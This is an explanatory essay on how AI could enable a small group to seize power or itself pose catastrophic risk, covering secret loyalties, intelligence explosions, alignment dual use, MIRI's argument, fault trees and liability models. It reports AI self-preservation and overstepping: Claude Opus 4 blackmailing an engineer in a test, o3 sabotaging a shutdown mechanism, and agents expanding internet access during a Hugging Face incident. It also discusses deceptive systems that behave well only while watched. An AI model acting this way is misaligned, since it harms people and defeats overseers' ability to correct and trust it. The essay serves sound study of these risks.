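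Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Training it also takes a lot of technical work, so an executive could hardly arrange it today without colleagues noticing. If the research were automated, those colleagues would no longer be there to notice. Outside auditors might still find a hidden loyalty if they had enough access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams searched an AI system for a hidden objective. The teams that could inspect its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the system did not. If a company withheld its training data, perhaps to protect trade secrets, auditors would be limited to questioning the system, as the unsuccessful team was.

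The third way is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had superhuman help with strategy and hacking, people could still keep one another in check. But rising costs may leave only a few companies able to compete, and a government may merge those few into one project. Access could also narrow inside a project. Many employees use the newest systems today because they need them for their research. Once AI does the research, managers can take that access away, and they will have good reason to, since it would be dangerous for superhuman hacking tools to spread.

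The three can also work together. Davidson and colleagues imagine an official, Nathan Reeves, who runs Project Prometheus, a centralised American AI project, in 2030. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. The project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect the loyalty, and the armed forces deploy the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

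Reeves is more plausible than an ordinary villain because he doesn't set out to seize power and believes he is preventing something worse. But the story can't show how many real officials would act as he does. Davidson and colleagues show that a route to power could open, which is a reason to block it, but they don't say how common people like Reeves are or how likely anyone is to take that route.

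### What self-improvement adds

Even slow automation of armies could give a leader too much power. AI self-improvement increases the danger because it could quickly give a small group a very large workforce and a very large lead.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Since the copies would work day and night, even a million of them could work as many hours as about five million people. Roughly 20 million people worldwide now work in research and development.

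Davidson also estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. A competitor four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, and ChatGPT. Delayed releases would hide this gap from competitors, parliament, the courts and the army. The estimate is one researcher's forecast.

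A lead can grow even if the leader does nothing to hold others back. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with two economies that follow the same curve, one of them a step ahead. Let the size of the follower's economy at time *t* be

*E*(*t*) = e^(*t*^*n*),

and let the leader's be the same function one unit of time later. If *n* = 1, this is ordinary exponential growth, and the leader stays about 2.7 times as large forever. If *n* = 2, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the ratio between the two economies is

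e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t*+1).

The leader is then about 20 times as large as the follower at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that growth keeps accelerating. If both economies eventually reached the same physical limit, the follower would catch up, so the leader would have to use the advantage before then.

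### Where each feedback loop places power

How few people could gain such a lead depends on what drives the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build the next AI system. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

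Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over the loops in that order, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves. Each explosion therefore also includes the earlier loops.

| What drives the explosion | Slowest step | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Training a new system, about three months | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
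| Software and chip technology | Making enough of the new chips, many months | Also the chip industry, including firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories, years | Also mining, construction and energy firms in many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

A software explosion concentrates power the most because the leader already owns the chips it needs and can get more out of them with better algorithms. It doesn't need suppliers to deliver anything or foreign governments to approve exports. This frees the leader from depending on other companies, much as robot soldiers would free a ruler from depending on human soldiers.

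Once progress requires better chips, other companies regain their bargaining power. A Dutch manufacturer can refuse to ship a chipmaking machine, or its government can demand a say in how the customer uses it. An intelligence explosion that also needs new factories would spread power most widely, but sharing power among more states would not protect their citizens from their own rulers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think authoritarian countries might do particularly well in such an explosion, since they can approve construction quickly and may be able to save and invest more of their income.

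It is uncertain whether the software loop is strong enough to sustain an explosion by itself. In one scenario that the three consider plausible, software advances rapidly, then stalls after a gain equivalent to about a thousand times more computing power, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further progress then depends on chips and factories. A group that wanted to seize power would have the greatest advantage just as progress stalled, before it had to depend on suppliers again.

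### Why growth may favour the unscrupulous

The people who gain a lead in this way may be more reckless than most. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if dangerous technologies speed up growth, the countries and companies most willing to take risks will get ahead. This adds to the race to the bottom, because the reckless gain a larger share of the world's wealth and power even if nobody changes their behaviour.

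Faster growth makes this effect stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that one country's safety and environmental rules reduce its growth rate by a tenth. If its rival grows by 3% a year, the rival gains an advantage of about 3% over ten years. If the rival's economy doubles every year, the advantage over the same period is about 67%.

New weapons could also give callous actors an advantage. A government that cares about its people cannot credibly threaten to release a plague that would kill many of them, but a callous group can. Forethought's paper expects some developments to have the opposite effect. For example, honest parties could cooperate more easily if AI negotiators examined both sides' secrets, reported only the agreement and forgot the rest. An actor that takes enough risks may also ruin itself before it dominates anyone.

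### Why a seizure of power might be permanent

Past tyrannies have ended when supporters deserted, subjects rebelled, foreign armies invaded or the ruler died without a capable heir. AI could make each of these less likely.

Human supporters can change their minds, but a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to scriptures and constitutions, which help institutions last for centuries because people can copy the text unchanged. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help the regime find rebels before they organised. The new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped with the coup, and AI systems could go on pursuing the ruler's aims after the ruler's death.

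Foreign enemies would be harder for the usurper to remove. If the usurper took over a country with an overwhelming lead in AI, that country might come to dominate the world. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if the usurper controlled only one state, other states could prevent permanent rule, unless they had permanently bound themselves by treaty not to interfere.

Competition would also make the stored copy less useful. A regime that runs the same AI system for decades falls behind foreign rivals who improve theirs, but each time it upgrades, it could misjudge the new version's loyalty. Permanent rule therefore seems much more plausible for a government with no serious rivals.

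### Better alignment and better tools for a usurper

Alignment research is supposed to prevent AI from taking over, but it may also make AI more useful to a person who wants to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this trade-off. Nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else, so a usurper can do more with AI that follows instructions more reliably.

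Some philosophers think the danger from whoever controls a superintelligence follows from what alignment means, since a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the danger depends on whose goals the system pursues. A system that serves a company's directors leaves everyone else exposed, but no one is left out if it serves everyone whose interests count morally. In practice, though, whoever can retrain the system can replace its goals with their own.

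Many current techniques work for good and bad goals alike. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer, whatever that is. The developers of constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI system does the rating, acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. Safety researchers also aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system from outside. Corrigibility lets a developer repair a mistaken goal but also lets a usurper install a new one.

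The danger also depends on whether the system's goals change along with its owner's. Under static alignment, the system's goals match the owner's now but may not change when the owner's do, whereas under dynamic alignment they do change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a usurper whose plans develop over several years. Static alignment makes such plans harder, but it could also leave a well-meaning owner with a system whose goals no longer match their own.

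Partial alignment could reduce both the risk that AI seizes power and the risk that people use AI to seize it, or it could combine them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope for systems aligned well enough not to seize power themselves but not so pliable that anyone can use them to do so. The risks could combine because someone may attempt a coup with an AI they wrongly believe is loyal. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the person who led the coup. Better alignment would not prevent the coup, but it would determine whether that person or the AI held power afterwards.

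The trade-off doesn't apply to every safety measure. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it gets unusual or manipulative requests, and doesn't help a usurper as directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think weaker competition, independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm would tend to reduce both misalignment and misuse. Publishing a powerful system for anyone to download is a harder case. It prevents a few people from monopolising the system, but it also removes most obstacles to misuse and makes it harder to ensure the system stays aligned.

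### Thieves, factories, rivals and insiders

Leaks and theft could stop any group from keeping a large lead. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold each year, and less wealthy developers can often match the leaders' results a year or two later. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but think that rising costs and faster progress will matter more. During an intelligence explosion, a stolen system would soon be out of date unless the thief could use it to do research, which takes many chips. A rival superpower might have enough chips, but a parliament or a newspaper would not, so theft does more to limit a usurper's power abroad than to protect people at home.

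Building factories and armies also takes time, and somebody would probably notice. But a coup may need very little force if others don't intervene. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A usurper could also hack robots that the army had already bought, or use superhuman political advice to win elections and dismantle the checks on their power without fighting.

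These replies don't fully answer the objection. Coups are rare in established democracies, so the coups in Dahomey and Ghana are weak evidence about the United States or Britain. Seizing power by hacking robot soldiers is possible only if the army has already deployed them widely. Davidson and colleagues think it less plausible that an executive would set out to build a private army in secret than that a company would first build a huge civilian industry, then convert it to weapons when the government tried to break the company up. Competition lawsuits often take years, which could be long enough for such a company to outgrow the government's ability to stop it.

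Rival states with nuclear weapons might deter a usurper from attacking them, but they would have less reason to risk war over who governs another country. Deterrence is therefore better protection against world domination than against a coup.

The last objection is that insiders would refuse to help. Some surely would, but AI may have replaced them before anyone gives an order they would refuse. They would have to object earlier, to decisions that look like ordinary management, such as automating a team of engineers or giving the chief executive unrestricted access to a new system.

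Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that GPT-4 withheld harmful answers even from its designers. However, Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it trains some unreleased research models not to refuse unsafe requests. Refusals in the public version protect against misuse by customers much better than against misuse by the company's managers. A more capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might resist its managers too, but if the developers had made a mistake, it could be just as hard to correct.

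Davidson and colleagues would rather divide the power to change the system. Several people would have to approve access to versions without safeguards, different teams would control different stages of development, and armies would buy from more than one AI project. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but they hope that most potential usurpers are opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not dismantle this many protections to get it.

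## The case that superintelligence is dangerous whatever its builders want

Some researchers think the builders' motives hardly affect the outcome, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. In their view, a usurper and a careful company that wants to cure cancer would both end up with a superintelligence that disobeys them, which would be of no use to either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, brought this case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case, and in it the institute's research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

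*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares experts who expect the first superintelligence to make its owner dominant with experts who expect it to wipe out humanity. The two groups largely agree on how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they disagree on whether developers will learn to control superintelligence before they build it.

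### Why almost any goal makes power useful

The argument concerns goal-directed systems, which steer towards an outcome and change their plans when something gets in the way. A system can do this without feelings or desires. For example, when an opponent blocks one line of attack, Stockfish, the top chess program, finds another. MIRI expects superintelligence to be just as persistent, because companies want AI that can finish long and complicated projects, which always run into obstacles.

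An instrumental goal is a means to another goal, and a few instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. Staying in operation is one of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Keeping the same final goal is another, because if developers retrain a system to do something else, it will stop working towards its original goal. Getting energy, money and computing power also helps with almost any goal. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that takes over the world's computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics.

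According to this argument, a superintelligence is likely to be dangerous whatever its final goal, because people could switch it off or build a rival, and they use land and energy that it could put to other uses. It wouldn't have to hate anyone. MIRI thinks it could kill everyone with as little thought as builders give the crabgrass when they clear a site, for instance by building so much machinery that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

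A system can have a reason to seek power and still not seek it, because taking over the world is risky and a system with a small, finite task would gain little by trying. The reason becomes strong only when the system has an open-ended goal and is likely to succeed in taking over. MIRI expects to see such systems, because people want AI to transform the world and are giving it the access it needs to do so.

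Existing systems show some of this behaviour. Amadori and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. In a test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Researchers set up both situations, so the results don't show how often this behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

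The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence in that respect, because nobody planned it as a test of power-seeking. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it, said the agents worked hard to improve their internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. However, they were still trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them. The incident supports the claim that AI systems may gather resources without being told to, but not the claim that they have lasting goals of their own.

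Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also argues that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would have reasons to seek power over humans. The danger then depends heavily on whether developers can avoid giving them such objectives.

### Why training may instil the wrong goal

Developers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what it will pursue.

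Giving a superintelligence a goal can go wrong in two ways. In a failure of outer alignment, developers choose a goal that turns out to be harmful when a superintelligence pursues it to the limit. In a failure of inner alignment, the system they build pursues a different goal from the one they chose. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, since choosing the right goal achieves nothing if developers can't instil it.

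The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors to pass on their genes, yet people ended up with many other goals, such as eating sweet and fatty food. This taste was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. Training an AI might likewise give it a goal that matches the intended one at first but departs from it once the AI can do much more.

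Rewarding good behaviour may not solve the problem. A system with the intended goal and one that behaves well only while watched can give identical answers, and training would then reward both equally. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know they are being watched. If developers reject every version whose internal reasoning looks dangerous, they may select for dangerous reasoning that is harder to see.

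Developers can't rely on trial and error either, because the decisive test comes only when a system has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that any builder would fail with present methods, and MIRI adds that this applies equally to companies, armies, democracies and dictatorships. MIRI thinks working out how to build safe superintelligence could take several generations of researchers, though it doesn't claim that doing so is impossible.

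### One misaligned system and its successors

Self-improvement could make a single failure permanent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that one unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. When people build each new system, a fault in one doesn't have to reappear in the next, but an AI system that builds its successor could pass on a fault or a secret loyalty.

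Ord also expects self-improvement to produce larger jumps in capability from one release to the next. Society might then never see the moderately powerful systems whose failures could have served as a warning.

Ord's point about successors is somewhat at odds with the claim that nobody can instil a chosen goal in an AI system. A misaligned system would face the same problem, and might build a successor that shares neither human goals nor its own. If it foresaw this, it would have a reason not to build the successor. This is only limited reassurance, because the system might be better at alignment than its makers were, and if it tried and failed, people would still face a misaligned successor.

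### Four cases with invented numbers

In the combined risk, testing works if developers give it enough time. An illustration with invented numbers shows how this differs from the risk from AI alone. Suppose a new system has a fatal flaw, and that in each week of testing the testers have the same chance of finding it if they haven't found it yet. The chance that they miss it altogether is

exp(−*T*/*τ*),

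where *T* is the testing time and *τ* is the typical time needed to find the flaw. If they test for exactly *τ*, they miss the flaw 37% of the time, and if they test for twice as long, 14%.

Cooperative builders test for 12 months, even when faster progress is possible. Competing builders test for three months if self-improvement is slow and for half a month if it is fast. The table gives the chance of missing the flaw for three values of *τ*.

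| Self-improvement | Builders | Testing time | *τ* = 2 months | *τ* = 2 years | *τ* = 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Cooperative | 12 months | 0.25% | 61% | 99% |
| Fast | Cooperative | 12 months | 0.25% | 61% | 99% |
| Slow | Competing | 3 months | 22% | 88% | Over 99% |
| Fast | Competing | Half a month | 78% | 98% | Over 99% |

When *τ* is two months, fast self-improvement adds no risk on its own, because cooperative builders don't use the extra speed to shorten their tests. Competition alone raises the chance of a miss to 22%, and competition and speed together raise it to 78%. More than half of the danger therefore exists only when both are present. In this example, slowing self-improvement would help a good deal, but ending the competition would help far more.

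Repeated self-improvement makes the differences larger. Suppose each of ten successive systems has a new flaw, and any flaw the builders miss corrupts all the later systems. Cooperative builders have about a 2.5% chance of missing at least one. Competing builders have a 92% chance if self-improvement is slow, and are practically certain to miss one if it is fast.

When *τ* is 100 years, all four cases are deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares see the problem roughly this way, because a system that behaves well whenever anyone tests it can pass a year of tests as easily as two weeks of them. Incentives then matter only because they affect whether anyone builds a superintelligence. In their review of the argument, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss why people might build and deploy power-seeking systems anyway. People could do so out of greed or rivalry, or because they honestly misjudge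 the danger.

The middle column shows that cooperation can still help when the problem is harder. If *τ* is two years, a year of testing is far too little, but ten years would reduce the chance of a miss to below 1%. Only builders without close rivals could wait that long.

The formula leaves out what happens after the testers find the flaw. MIRI stresses that people can recognise a dangerous system without knowing how to make it safe, and a developer under pressure might release it after a superficial repair. The formula also assumes that there is a fatal flaw to find, which is disputed.

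### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 many analysts divided the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk. They argued that technology can change people's surroundings and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices, and that existing incentives can make the technology more dangerous.

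Accidents, misuse and structural risks differ in what would prevent them. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and misuse might not happen if a malicious person had other motives or no access to the system. Changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressure.

One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

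In these terms, the risk from AI alone is one of accident, and a coup with obedient AI is misuse. The combined risk is closer to the Uber crash, which was an accident with structural causes.

These categories can obscure who is responsible. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant argued that a catastrophe caused by negligence fits neither "accident" nor "misuse". Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. An executive who cuts testing from three months to two weeks under pressure from rivals has still made a choice.

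### A fault tree of routes to catastrophe

Engineers use fault trees to study how disasters could happen in places such as nuclear power stations. They put the disaster at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for self-improving AI. The catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

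1. AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
2. People build a "seed AI" capable of starting the process.
3. Containment fails, and the resulting superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Preventing any one of them would avoid this kind of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop people from building the seed AI because they doubt that anyone could reliably contain a superintelligence or give it safe goals. More optimistic researchers see several independent chances to avert disaster.

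The lower levels of the tree show many ways the AI's goals could end up unsafe. Developers might not try to make them safe, or they might have the wrong theory, make a coding error or be sabotaged. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that the goals are safe before launch. Others would train the AI's goals while it improves itself, which works only if the process is slow enough for people to intervene. Barrett and Baum note that skipping the proof could allow an earlier launch, which would appeal to projects in a race. They mark two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one safety measure would be enough or several would be needed.

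Self-interest can affect several branches at once, though it has no branch of its own. A developer in a hurry is more likely to build a seed AI, to skip containment and to neglect the AI's goals. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these events can therefore understate the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three has a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a race between developers, and that each event is 90% likely in a race and 10% likely without one. Each is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of all three rises to 36.5%.

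Barrett and Baum didn't estimate any probabilities because the evidence was too uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which precautions to prioritize. The tree is therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for judging how worried to be.

### What each view implies about remedies

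Zwetsloot and Dafoe link accidents to technical remedies, such as making AI systems easier to understand, and they link misuse to limits on who can obtain dangerous tools. For structural risks, they recommend norms and institutions that change everyone's behaviour together.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an accident, but they don't think greater care by engineers would be enough to prevent it, and one company that stops can't prevent the others from continuing. MIRI wants a worldwide halt until developers can align superintelligence. As a first step, governments would build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing on a procedure for shutting it down. Oversight by the United States and a few allies would not be enough.

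Milder measures might work if testing can find the flaws in months or a few years. Ord mentions limits on monthly capability gains, compulsory pauses at set capability levels and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. Such rules would give testers more time, but would only postpone the catastrophe if testing could never find the flaws and no better method emerged.

People who mainly fear that someone will use AI to seize power might support a halt but worry about the monitored sites, since concentrating advanced AI in a few places could help whoever controls them. The safeguards they favor, such as dividing the power to change a system, achieve little if the system obeys nobody.

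### Objections to the AI-alone view

The comparison with evolution is open to challenge because natural selection has no foresight, while developers choose the training data, examine unfinished systems and change course when something looks wrong. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions first and then build on them. The human taste for sweets shows that a goal can drift away from what a selection process rewards, but not how often this would happen when engineers are trying to prevent it.

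Another objection is that no evidence could refute the view. If a dangerous system behaves well until it can win, good behaviour doesn't count against the theory. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The book's fictional disaster doesn't provide a test either, since it is only an example of what might happen, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes.

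Defenders can reply that optimists can't safely test a superintelligence either. Tools that directly revealed a system's goals would provide better evidence, but MIRI expects the outlook to remain grim even if such tools worked. An argument so insensitive to evidence may justify great caution, but it is a weak basis for a probability above 90%.

Russell and his collaborators argue that intelligence doesn't necessarily make an AI resist shutdown. If a system aims at whatever a person wants and is unsure what that is, it has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person knows better what they want. But developers would still have to instil that aim and that uncertainty, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't do.

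By some economists' reasoning, a superintelligence would keep people alive to trade with them, because even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner (the principle of comparative advantage). MIRI replies that this principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has, and points out that people stopped keeping most working horses once they had cars. The reply is convincing if a superintelligence can replace human labour cheaply and seize resources at little risk.

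A superintelligence's power to cause a catastrophe is also in question, since thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments or factories to the same degree. MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which gives them almost 200 years of thought each week. It concedes that their technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times as fast, but thinks they could rely on careful simulation and very small machines. Physical delays would give people more time to respond, but only if they knew they were in danger.

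The most promising way to avoid this danger may be to use weaker AI systems to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. MIRI calls such plans unsound, arguing that alignment research is so complex that using unaligned AI to do it would be hazardous. The approach depends largely on whether a system can be good enough to do that research but too weak to take over. If such systems exist, slow self-improvement could give researchers years to work with them, but fast self-improvement in a race might leave only weeks.

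## The case that self-interest restrains developers

People who expect self-interest to restrain developers point out that a developer who releases a lethal superintelligence cannot escape the harm, and neither can its investors or the officials who allowed the release. A factory owner who pollutes a river, by contrast, can live upstream. If premise 3 exaggerates how much of the harm falls on others, developers may slow down voluntarily when the danger becomes serious.

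Commercial pressure should also make developers careful about failures much smaller than a catastrophe. A bank will stop using an AI system that sends money to the wrong accounts. If a system harms people, courts can make its developer pay damages, investors can sell their shares, and a government can ban it.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that doubts a sudden takeoff, argues that developers have commercial reasons for restraint. Training the best systems costs so much that companies must eventually earn the money back from wide use, which depends on regulators, courts and the public accepting the technology. Neither companies nor customers want AI agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions or do strange things nobody asked for. The essay also rejects a sharp division between safety and capability, because better engineering often makes a system easier to control,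 and AI that speeds up research should speed up research on monitoring too. It adds that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since employers have always managed imperfectly loyal employees with incentives and supervision.

The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. Customers would have no complaints about a system that behaves well until it can seize power. If a company uses its best system only for internal research, customers never test it, and a regulator who approves products may never hear of it. The research still depends on revenue from the company's products, so a scandal could slow it down, but a dangerous internal system could do harm without causing a scandal first.

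When one company's system causes a disaster, customers and lawmakers may turn against the entire industry. That gives its rivals a reason to press for common standards, but it also means that the careless company bears only part of the reputational damage.

### What a company can lose

In principle, courts could correct this by making developers pay for all the harm they cause, which would turn an external cost into a business expense. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) explains why that fails when the harm exceeds what the responsible party owns. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 liability for an accident exactly like a $30,000 one, because they would lose everything either way.

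Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *L* the harm to everyone and *y* the company's assets. Society does best if the company minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*,

but if *y* is smaller than *L*, a company that cares only about its average returns minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*.

An AI developer worth $1 trillion might run a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 billion, but the developer's share is at most $10 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would save society five times that much in expected damage.

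The developer may also build something it should not build at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear power station that could cause billions in losses.

Courts can do better with a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a precaution costs $8 billion and halves the 1% risk. If the developer has to pay for every accident regardless of how careful it was, the precaution saves it only $5 billion in expected payments, so it doesn't take the precaution. Under a negligence rule, the precaution frees it from liability and saves it $10 billion in expected payments, so it spends the $8 billion.

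Negligence liability works only if a court knows what proper care looks like. Engineers could list the precautions for a power station, but nobody has such a list for superintelligence. A developer that met the standard would also pay nothing for any harm from the remaining risk, so it might build a system that is not worth building even with every available precaution.

Insurance can cover losses that a company couldn't pay for itself, but companies have little reason to buy enough of it. In the $10 trillion example, nine tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the developer would otherwise never bear. A law could therefore require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions about risky activities, though they may also shut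 out firms with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't. An insurer could check whether a data centre has a working shutdown procedure much more easily than whether managers listen to worried researchers.

Insurers have limited assets too, so insurance raises the limit on what victims can recover but doesn't remove it. A developer's shareholders can lose no more than they invested in it. But a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has more at stake, because a $10 trillion disaster would also damage its other holdings. It might press the developer to slow down if it learned of the danger in time.

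Liability gives a developer no reason to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone, however large its assets or insurance policy, because nobody would be left to sue. The only self-interested reason left is that the people who run it want to stay alive.

### How much risk a mortal would accept

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction could be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In his first model, society runs an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed risk of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

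annual risk × value of a year of life < 10%,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000. With an annual risk of 2%, the left side comes to 12%, so society should never start. With a risk of 1%, it comes to 6%, and society should continue until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

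How soon they become that rich depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times as rich and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. Society stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones invented the annual risks for illustration, so the results mainly show how much the answer depends on assumptions that reasonable people dispute.

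In his second model, society decides once whether to use AI, and using it carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

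| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption, same mortality | Unlimited consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, but a longer life justifies a large one. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, whereas Jones values an extra year of life as highly as the years before it. The added years can therefore offset those a catastrophe would take away. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and changed nothing else, a person who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of dying immediately.

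Jones's cut-offs apply to a planner who weighs everyone's interests, and a rich developer who thought only of consumption should be more cautious. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 69 years of consumption to someone who consumes ten times as much as the average American. For 10% more consumption, the average American would accept a risk of about 1.7%, but the richer person would accept only 0.14%. Money is a poor reason for an executive to risk their life. The hope of living much longer is a better reason, and the desire for rank or power may matter more than either.

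### Surgery now or later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the prospect of longer lives much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

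(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Someone who can also wait should accept much less, and Bostrom's timing model shows how much. Let *m* be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, which is 2.5% if people have 40 years left, and let *r* be the rate at which safety research reduces *p*. Then:

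1. Waiting a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by about *r* × *p*.
2. It also brings a chance *m* of dying during that year. This is a loss only if the launch would have gone well, so the cost is about *m* × (1 − *p*).
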